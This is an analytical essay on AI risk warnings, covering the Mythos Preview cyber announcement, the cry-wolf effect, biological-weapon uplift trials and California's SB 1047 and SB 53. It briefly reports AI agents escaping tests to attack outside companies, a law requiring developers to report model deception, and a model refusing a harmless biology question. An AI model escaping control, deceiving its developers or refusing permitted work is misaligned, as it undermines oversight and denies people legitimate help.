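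The point about incentives is harder to answer. Anthropic did not give up all the income from Mythos Preview, because it planned to charge the partners once their free credits ran out. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity". Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, called the announcement a publicity success "if nothing else". Many of his colleagues thought the model was about what they had expected. Swire noted that corporate security chiefs and security vendors also have reasons to stress the worst case, so some who endorsed the warning had their own interests in doing so.

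Both men still considered the model a significant advance. Some people who deal with software flaws for a living saw the same trend. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, who used to receive AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong. About a month before he spoke, the reports suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither was judging Mythos Preview, so their experience can't confirm Anthropic's account of it. But they had seen the effects of AI in their own work rather than relying on a company's description.

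The developer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that Anthropic's caution was probably justified. This seems about right. A company's financial interest in a warning is a reason to look for outside evidence, and there was some in this case.

People who accept the danger can still disagree about how to respond. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power over AI, while governments and industry spend too little on making software and infrastructure harder to attack.

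### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to ignore warnings after earlier ones proved false. Much of the research on it concerns tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. This research doesn't clearly show whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes caused more casualties in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Kevin Simmons later repeated this finding in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and saw merit in reducing false alarms even at the risk of missing some storms. The obvious explanation is that people in those areas had stopped taking shelter, but casualty figures can't show this directly, and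 places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the statistics did not capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such pattern. People overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their impressions of the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual one. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. It is hard to see how a ratio people don't know could change their behaviour, although they might react to their own experience without keeping count. Survey answers may also differ from what people do during a warning.

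*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) describes the earlier findings as mixed and shows that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado misses a house by ten miles, the forecaster may consider the warning a success while the householder considers it a false alarm. People also judge a warning system by the storms it misses, so *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) studied how people perceive both kinds of error. A forecaster who warns less often to protect her credibility will eventually fail to warn about a real tornado.

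The effect could well be stronger for AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, but heeding a warning about AI may mean delaying a valuable product or passing a law. Tornado warnings also come from one official service, whereas AI warnings come from many people, and the public may not distinguish between them, so an academic who has never exaggerated could lose credibility because of what people think OpenAI said in 2019.

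In Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), researchers Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn report that people are more likely to trust and follow a bad-weather warning if it includes a probability.

### How much a false alarm should count

Listeners can also use a probability to judge how much credibility a warner should lose when nothing happens. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two possibilities: the warner is well calibrated, so that things she calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, or she is warning about nothing. Companies then release five models that she warned about, and all five prove harmless.

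If she gave each model a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and was well calibrated, each had a 95% chance of being harmless. If the five cases are independent, the chance that all five would be harmless is 0.95^5, or 0.77. If there was never any danger, that chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the listener's confidence that she is well calibrated should fall from 50% to 0.77 / (0.77 + 1), or 44%.

If she gave each model a 50% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that five in a row would be harmless was 0.5^5, or about 3%. The listener's confidence should then fall to about 3%.

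| Stated chance of harm, per model | Chance of five harmless models if she is calibrated | Listener's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 49% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Someone who warns of a 5% chance of harm from each model would need 68 harmless models in a row to lose as much credibility as someone who warns of a 50% chance would lose after five. When a warning includes no probability, listeners have to guess one. If the warner means 5% and the audience hears 50%, five harmless models will nearly destroy the warner's credibility when they should barely have reduced it. OpenAI gave no probability for GPT-2, and "too dangerous to release" sounds far more certain than "not sure".

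A warner who gives low probabilities can be wrong for years before anyone notices, so a person who cared mainly about her reputation could attach 5% to everything. The example is also too generous, because it allows only for a calibrated warner and one with nothing to warn about. A single disaster would then prove the warner right, but in reality a careless alarmist will occasionally be right by luck.

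Warnings are even harder to score when people act on them. Suppose the warner puts the chance of serious harm at 50% if a company releases the model without safeguards. The company adds safeguards that cut the chance to 5%, and no serious harm occurs. After five such cases, the listener's confidence should be 44%, but a listener who forgets about the safeguards will put it at 3%. A warner can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit precautions for every disaster that doesn't occur.

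That excuse is weak for GPT-2, because several groups had replicated the model within months and larger language models were public before OpenAI released the full version. It is stronger for Mythos Preview. OpenBSD's developers have repaired the 27-year-old flaw, so the lack of attacks through it on updated machines is not evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. Marcus's remark two months after the announcement that the world had not ended isn't much of a test either, because Anthropic hadn't said that it would and the public never had the unrestricted model.

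The AI Security Institute's test was fairer because it measured what the model could do, without waiting for someone to misuse it. If Mythos Preview had got no further through the simulated attack than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's claim of a leap in ability would have looked exaggerated, whatever precautions the company had taken.

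## Warnings about biological weapons and the laboratory trial that tested them

One of the most common warnings about AI is that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a version of this warning from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He fears that AI could give a malicious person of ordinary ability the intelligence they lack, and that if enough such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it.

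Researchers can test part of this warning without waiting for a disaster. In an uplift study, they give beginners harmless laboratory work and see whether those with access to AI do better than those without it.

### Answers and plans on paper

The early studies involved no laboratory work. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four pathogens that might cause one and given advice on producing them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

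That conclusion goes well beyond the exercise, which recorded only what chatbots told students. Nobody tried to make anything, and no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the chatbots had added.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, compared attack plans made with and without a chatbot. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. Every team could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. DailyAI reports that teams with chatbots produced marginally less viable plans and that no team produced a workable one. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh objected that RAND had also made the stronger claim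 that language models do not increase the risk, when it had tested only planning. Mouton warned that future models might do better.

OpenAI published its own study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too little to be conclusive. The Decoder noted that OpenAI also found this kind of information fairly easy to find online without AI.

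These studies mattered to the argument over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model, so evidence of danger found after release comes too late. Supporters of restrictions could cite the MIT exercise and opponents could cite RAND, but the evidence in both cases consisted of answers and plans. A chatbot's description of a method doesn't show that the reader can carry it out, and a team's failure to plan an attack with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

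By 2025, models had become much better at written tests. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* describes a test of practical laboratory problems on which virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. In a later study, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI help scored 28% on the same test. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% alone, so the novices were missing much of what the models could provide. The study reported a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy across all its tasks, but *Novice Uplift?* (2026) points out that this was a rise from 5% to 17%, on computers rather than in a laboratory.

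### Hands-on skill

Many biologists object that information was never the main obstacle. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, expected most people to be held back by a lack of equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions have been public for decades and that biologists learn to follow them by failing repeatedly while working beside someone experienced. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly.

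Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risk also mention the cult, citing its 1995 nerve-gas attack in Tokyo, which killed 13, because they worry that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. Both sides can use the example because the cult had the money and the intent but lacked some of the expertise, and they disagree about whether a chatbot could have supplied that expertise.

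In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argue in reply that critics lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and they point to the many students who learn these every year. Most of those students have teachers, though, so this is better evidence that people can learn the skills than that a beginner could learn them alone from a screen.

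### The randomized trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the claim in a laboratory. Most of them worked at Active Site, a research non-profit. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The researchers had the companies' safety filters switched off, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

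Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked separately, using low-risk materials, on tasks representing the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

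Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The main result therefore depends on nine successes. If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
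| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Cell culture came closest to significance, and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

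The trial's results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture without a teacher, which surprised the researchers because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they didn't have to obtain the laboratory or materials themselves.

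### What the trial can exclude

On the main measure, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. They ran this post hoc analysis after the planned one had proved too insensitive, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

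Success rates were lower than expected, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups. The researchers had chosen the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

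The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The trial also left out steps a real attacker would have to complete, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate stages, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks and a newer model.

Even so, the result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

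| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. Perhaps experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups may be partly chance. The virologists' forecasts also look better in relative terms. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate. The superforecasters expected AI to double the rate.

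### Why the beginners failed

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the low success rate in the laboratory. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a planning decision in the cloning task that people could make entirely on a computer.

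The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many had requested several options that happened to include the right one. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt. If those 29 are the right group to count, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 21%.

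The models had often given wrong advice about the plan. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could therefore find more uplift.

The 41% probably overstates how much a good plan helps, since people who settled on one may also have been better at laboratory work. Even with a good plan, 17 of the 29 failed. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it without anyone becoming more skilful.

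### Precautions before proof

AI companies had begun to act before the trial ended. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives expected some successors to o3 to reach the high-risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing and reducing the dangers of its models. OpenAI said it wasn't willing to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

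"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "our model can do this", and the trial doesn't contradict the weaker claim. The companies relied heavily on written tests to make their decisions. Those tests were reassuring while models did worse than experts, but once models overtook the experts, the results couldn't show whether a model was safe or dangerous.

METR (2026) argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. METR is an AI evaluation organisation where another of the trial's senior authors works. Filters take months to build, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. If a later trial shows a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one people have already downloaded.

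Precautions can also hinder legitimate researchers. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biology researcher reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a colleague's question about a method for preparing clinical samples. All the open-weight models he tried answered it, and the colleague, an expert on the subject, rated the best two above an earlier Claude model. This was one harmless question, so it doesn't show how those models would respond to a dangerous one. But it suggests that strict filters on a few companies' products can frustrate scientists while leaving other sources of help available.

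Some precautions against biological weapons are useful regardless of how much chatbots help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA among its November 2026 stories. Such rules could obstruct an attacker whether he got his instructions from a chatbot or a library.

### Skilled groups

Hong and colleagues studied beginners working alone, so their result can't be extended to a trained team. They point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, which the beginners often couldn't do. The advice that misled the beginners might delay an experienced virologist by only a few minutes.

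There are also far fewer experts, and as Transformer points out, people who want to commit such attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to do so. But a skilled group starts much closer to a working weapon, so even a small amount of help could matter more. Amodei also fears that AI could let experts cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

There is little public evidence on the question. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies described worrying answers to *The New York Times*. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn’t thought to ask". Kevin Esvelt, who had worked on the MIT exercise, gave similar accounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and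 did not enable real-world harm. Relman is much better placed than a student to judge whether an answer is useful, but these accounts describe only the chatbots' answers and don't show whether someone could use them to make a weapon.

The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026, reports that Anthropic had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some suspicious requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, nevertheless thought current chatbots had a relatively limited effect on the overall risk, though he expected this could change with models designed specifically for biological research.

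A trial with expert teams would be harder to run. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that the research would need closer oversight because its results could be misused. For now, people who worry about skilled groups rely mostly on judgement, as everyone who worried about novices did before 2026.

### What a warner gains from a test

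The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the trial. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. The funders could have had a motive to want either result, since a company might like to hear that its product is harmless, and an alarming finding would help a biosecurity group raise money. But they had no authority over the design, and the researchers committed to a main measure before they began. The published result was one that many people worried about the risk had not expected.

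This should make them more credible the next time they report a danger, because they have shown that they will publish an unwelcome result and have given critics a method to examine before anyone knows the next trial's results. A sceptic who cites the 5.2% against the warning will find it awkward to reject the same experiment if a later model produces 25%. The trial cost $1.9 million, little compared with what the companies spend on models.

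Publishing the result also carries a risk, because people who hear only that AI gave "no uplift" may count the warning as a false alarm and pay less attention to the next one (the cry-wolf effect).

People who warn about AI can also lose credibility by explaining away every result that doesn't support their warnings. Newer models, skilled teams and bad advice are all fair reasons for caution about this trial, but someone determined to stay worried could always find another. Warners can guard against this by saying beforehand which results would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do this for their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

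Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters expected a repeat with 2026 models to find only about 7% succeeding with AI, which could prove too low this time.

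## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed its veto

Lawmakers often have to respond to a warning before anyone has tested it properly. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district is home to the most prominent AI companies, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, two years before the results of the laboratory trial. The bill would have turned warnings about catastrophic risk into legal duties for companies that train the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener, and in September 2026 he asked advisers how to bring back some of what he had vetoed.

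Safety advocates were involved in the bill from the start. Its sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill in the California legislature, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a non-profit best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the early version contained safeguards for powerful models, rules for companies that rent out computing power, and a new state body to oversee development.

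### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

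The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer could have cited studies like RAND's to argue that this exclusion applied.

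Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required an independent audit every year from 2026 and a report of any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

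Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty for false statements about compliance. The final text also required developers to take "reasonable care", where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

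The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Its members would have included someone from the AI industry, someone from the open-source community, an AI safety expert, a weapons expert and two academics. None could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The legislature evidently wanted advice from people who knew the industry but distrusted anyone with a financial stake in it. It might have struggled to find someone who built frontier models but owned no shares in a company that did.

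### Objections based on misreadings

Most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats opposed the bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Eight other Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it if it passed.

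Some opponents misread the bill. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any copies the developer controlled. Open models that other people had downloaded and were running on their own computers would have kept working, though opponents warned that the "kill switch" would let a developer disable them and break products built on them. The bill's perjury penalty, which Wiener later removed, applied only to people who knowingly lied, so the fear that engineers could go to prison for misjudging a model's safety was also mistaken.

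Many start-ups also thought the bill covered them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed it, ran an AI start-up called World Labs that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Training a model from scratch would have brought World Labs under the bill only if it spent more than two fifths of that money on computing for that one model. But Li's published objection was the broader one that the bill would harm American innovation, and a start-up that never trains a large model still depends on companies that do.

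Some of the critics may have been reading earlier drafts, since the text changed several times in six months. Software developers also have little practice in reading the definitions in a bill. In this dispute, the safety advocates understood the text correctly, while many of the people closest to AI development were unfamiliar with the law.

### Conflicts with how developers build models

The most serious technical objection concerned open-weight models. A company could test a model thoroughly and publish its parameters, and a stranger could then spend a few thousand dollars retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests and use it to plan an attack. A company that runs its model on its own servers could notice the misuse and close the account, but a developer that has published its model's parameters can do neither. Yet the bill would have required developers to test for the risks of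 later modifications and to take reasonable care over modified copies.

Supporters could answer that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. A court would have compared a developer's precautions with those at companies with similarly powerful models, and the developer would not have been responsible for harm to which its model had not materially contributed. These limits help, although an open developer might still look careless beside a company that can monitor every user. The conflict was real, but I would attribute it to the danger itself rather than to a drafting error. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, publishing it irreversibly is riskier than renting out access.

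SB 1047's definition of a modified copy seems to have contained a drafting error. Read literally, it included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded cheaper modifications, presumably the ones legislators had most in mind. The mistake might not have mattered much, because other clauses required developers to test for the effects of later modifications in general, but a court would have had to resolve the question.

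It was also unclear what standard auditors would apply to developers. The bill required auditors to follow best practices, but in 2024 the field had few. The experts Newsom later appointed described current methods of testing models as "nascent and ad hoc". A company could have followed all its specialists' advice and still not known whether a judge would consider its care reasonable. The bill's supporters expected the state and standards bodies to supply guidance over time, so the first companies to train covered models would have faced most of the uncertainty.

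### Objections to liability

Some opponents didn't want developers to be liable for what other people did with a general-purpose tool. No amendment could have satisfied them completely, because the bill depended on the attorney general's power to sue. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes that power as a form of liability imposed on language model developers.

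Wiener replied that large AI companies had already made the commitments he was writing into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, thought it mostly required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

This is a good answer to a company that called the requirements impractical after promising to do much the same. But an enforceable promise constrains a company more than a voluntary one. A company can quietly revise its own policy when a competitor gets ahead, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to publish the change, and a prosecutor could have examined its decisions after a disaster. Whether a company should accept those constraints is mainly a question of values and incentives, so someone could fully understand the bill and how engineers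 train models and still oppose it.

### Companies and their employees

Anthropic objected to the bill in July 2024, mainly because it wanted the state to hold companies responsible for bad outcomes rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. Wiener adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. In August the company told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI remained opposed and argued that the federal government should set rules about national security.

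In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter supporting the bill. They were using what Hirschman called voice, and those still working at OpenAI were opposing their employer's position.

The signatories made up a small and self-selected share of the industry, so the letter doesn't show what most builders thought. But it does count against the idea that anyone who understood AI development would reject the bill. OpenAI's managers and the OpenAI employees who signed knew roughly the same things about training and testing but still disagreed. They probably differed over how far to trust companies, or over how much delay a small chance of catastrophe justifies.

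### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the warning. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he objected to how the bill chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For many harms, it is right to judge a system by how it is used. Mistakes matter less in a program that summarises emails than in one that chooses patients for surgery, and a hospital technician would understand this better than an engineer who only trains models.

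A rule that applied only to AI deployed in high-risk environments would be a poor fit for the harms in SB 1047. It would miss someone who wanted help with a biological weapon, because they would probably ask an ordinary chatbot at home, which no regulator would classify as a high-risk environment. It would also have missed the AI agents that attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, because they had escaped from tests and had not been deployed.

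Newsom also thought that a bill aimed at expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill's text supports this concern. The state could have lowered the threshold for computing operations, but a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would still have been outside the bill, however dangerous it was. Wiener complained in a statement published by the California Senate that Newsom was saying the bill went too far and also not far enough. Both criticisms could be true, since a rule can burden harmless large models while missing harmful small ones.

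Newsom refused to accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but he didn't explain what such an analysis would contain or what result would have persuaded him. If he meant evidence of actual disasters, getting it would have required waiting for one, which he had just rejected. He had a fair point if he meant tests and forecasts, because in 2024 the published studies of biological risk had found little or no help from chatbots. Wiener answered that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted the bill and that it did rest on empirical evidence. His first claim was about the drafters' credibility and gave Newsom no evidence of how fast the danger was growing.

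### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design better rules. He chose Li, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Critics could object that Li had a conflict of interest, since she had campaigned against the bill and ran an AI company.

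Still, the group did not dismiss the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the group and published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that California "trust but verify" by using the industry's expertise and having independent people check its claims. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who warns of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as normal technology.

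The group also addressed the problem Newsom had left open, arguing that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as harms that have already occurred. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The group advised policymakers to ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with search engines and other existing tools. The laboratory trial, which began that summer, measured this for beginners.

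Bommasani and colleagues reported that the evidence had grown since the veto, and also since their draft in March. They cited OpenAI's expectation that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats, safeguards that Anthropic had added to a new model because it couldn't rule out the need for them, and a Google model that had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. All three examples came from the companies' own reports, so lawmakers who wanted current evidence depended on the firms they might regulate. This is a strong argument for making those firms publish more and letting outsiders check what they publish.

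The group partly agreed with Newsom about model size. It wanted the state to consider a model's risk evaluations and how widely it was used, as well as the computing power behind it (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, came from the coalition behind SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Its opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, cite the working group.

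| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions | Published and updated yearly |
| Dangerous models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
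| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required; the company describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
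| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Staff responsible for safety risks |

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did almost nothing to address his main complaint about SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, applies whether or not a company deploys its model in a high-risk environment, and still leaves out small, specialised models. Perhaps he minded a crude threshold less when the duties attached to it were light, or perhaps the duties had always troubled him more than the threshold.

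In some respects SB 53 reflects a better understanding of AI development than SB 1047 did. It explicitly counts later rounds of training towards the threshold, which matters because developers now do much of their training after the first run. Developers must report if a model deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, a danger for which the working group had found new evidence. Large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law avoids the confusion over modified copies by imposing no separate duties for them.

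SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because SB 1047's larger fine would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows fines for failing to publish a document. Most of SB 53's duties also depend on a company's revenue, which protects small businesses but would let a company with billions from investors and few sales escape them.

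Contact with builders and researchers probably explains most of the improvements. It doesn't explain why the audits disappeared, because the working group had called third-party evaluations a key way to increase transparency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise after the veto that replaced regulatory control with transparency. However much either man knew about AI, Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had refused a stronger bill.

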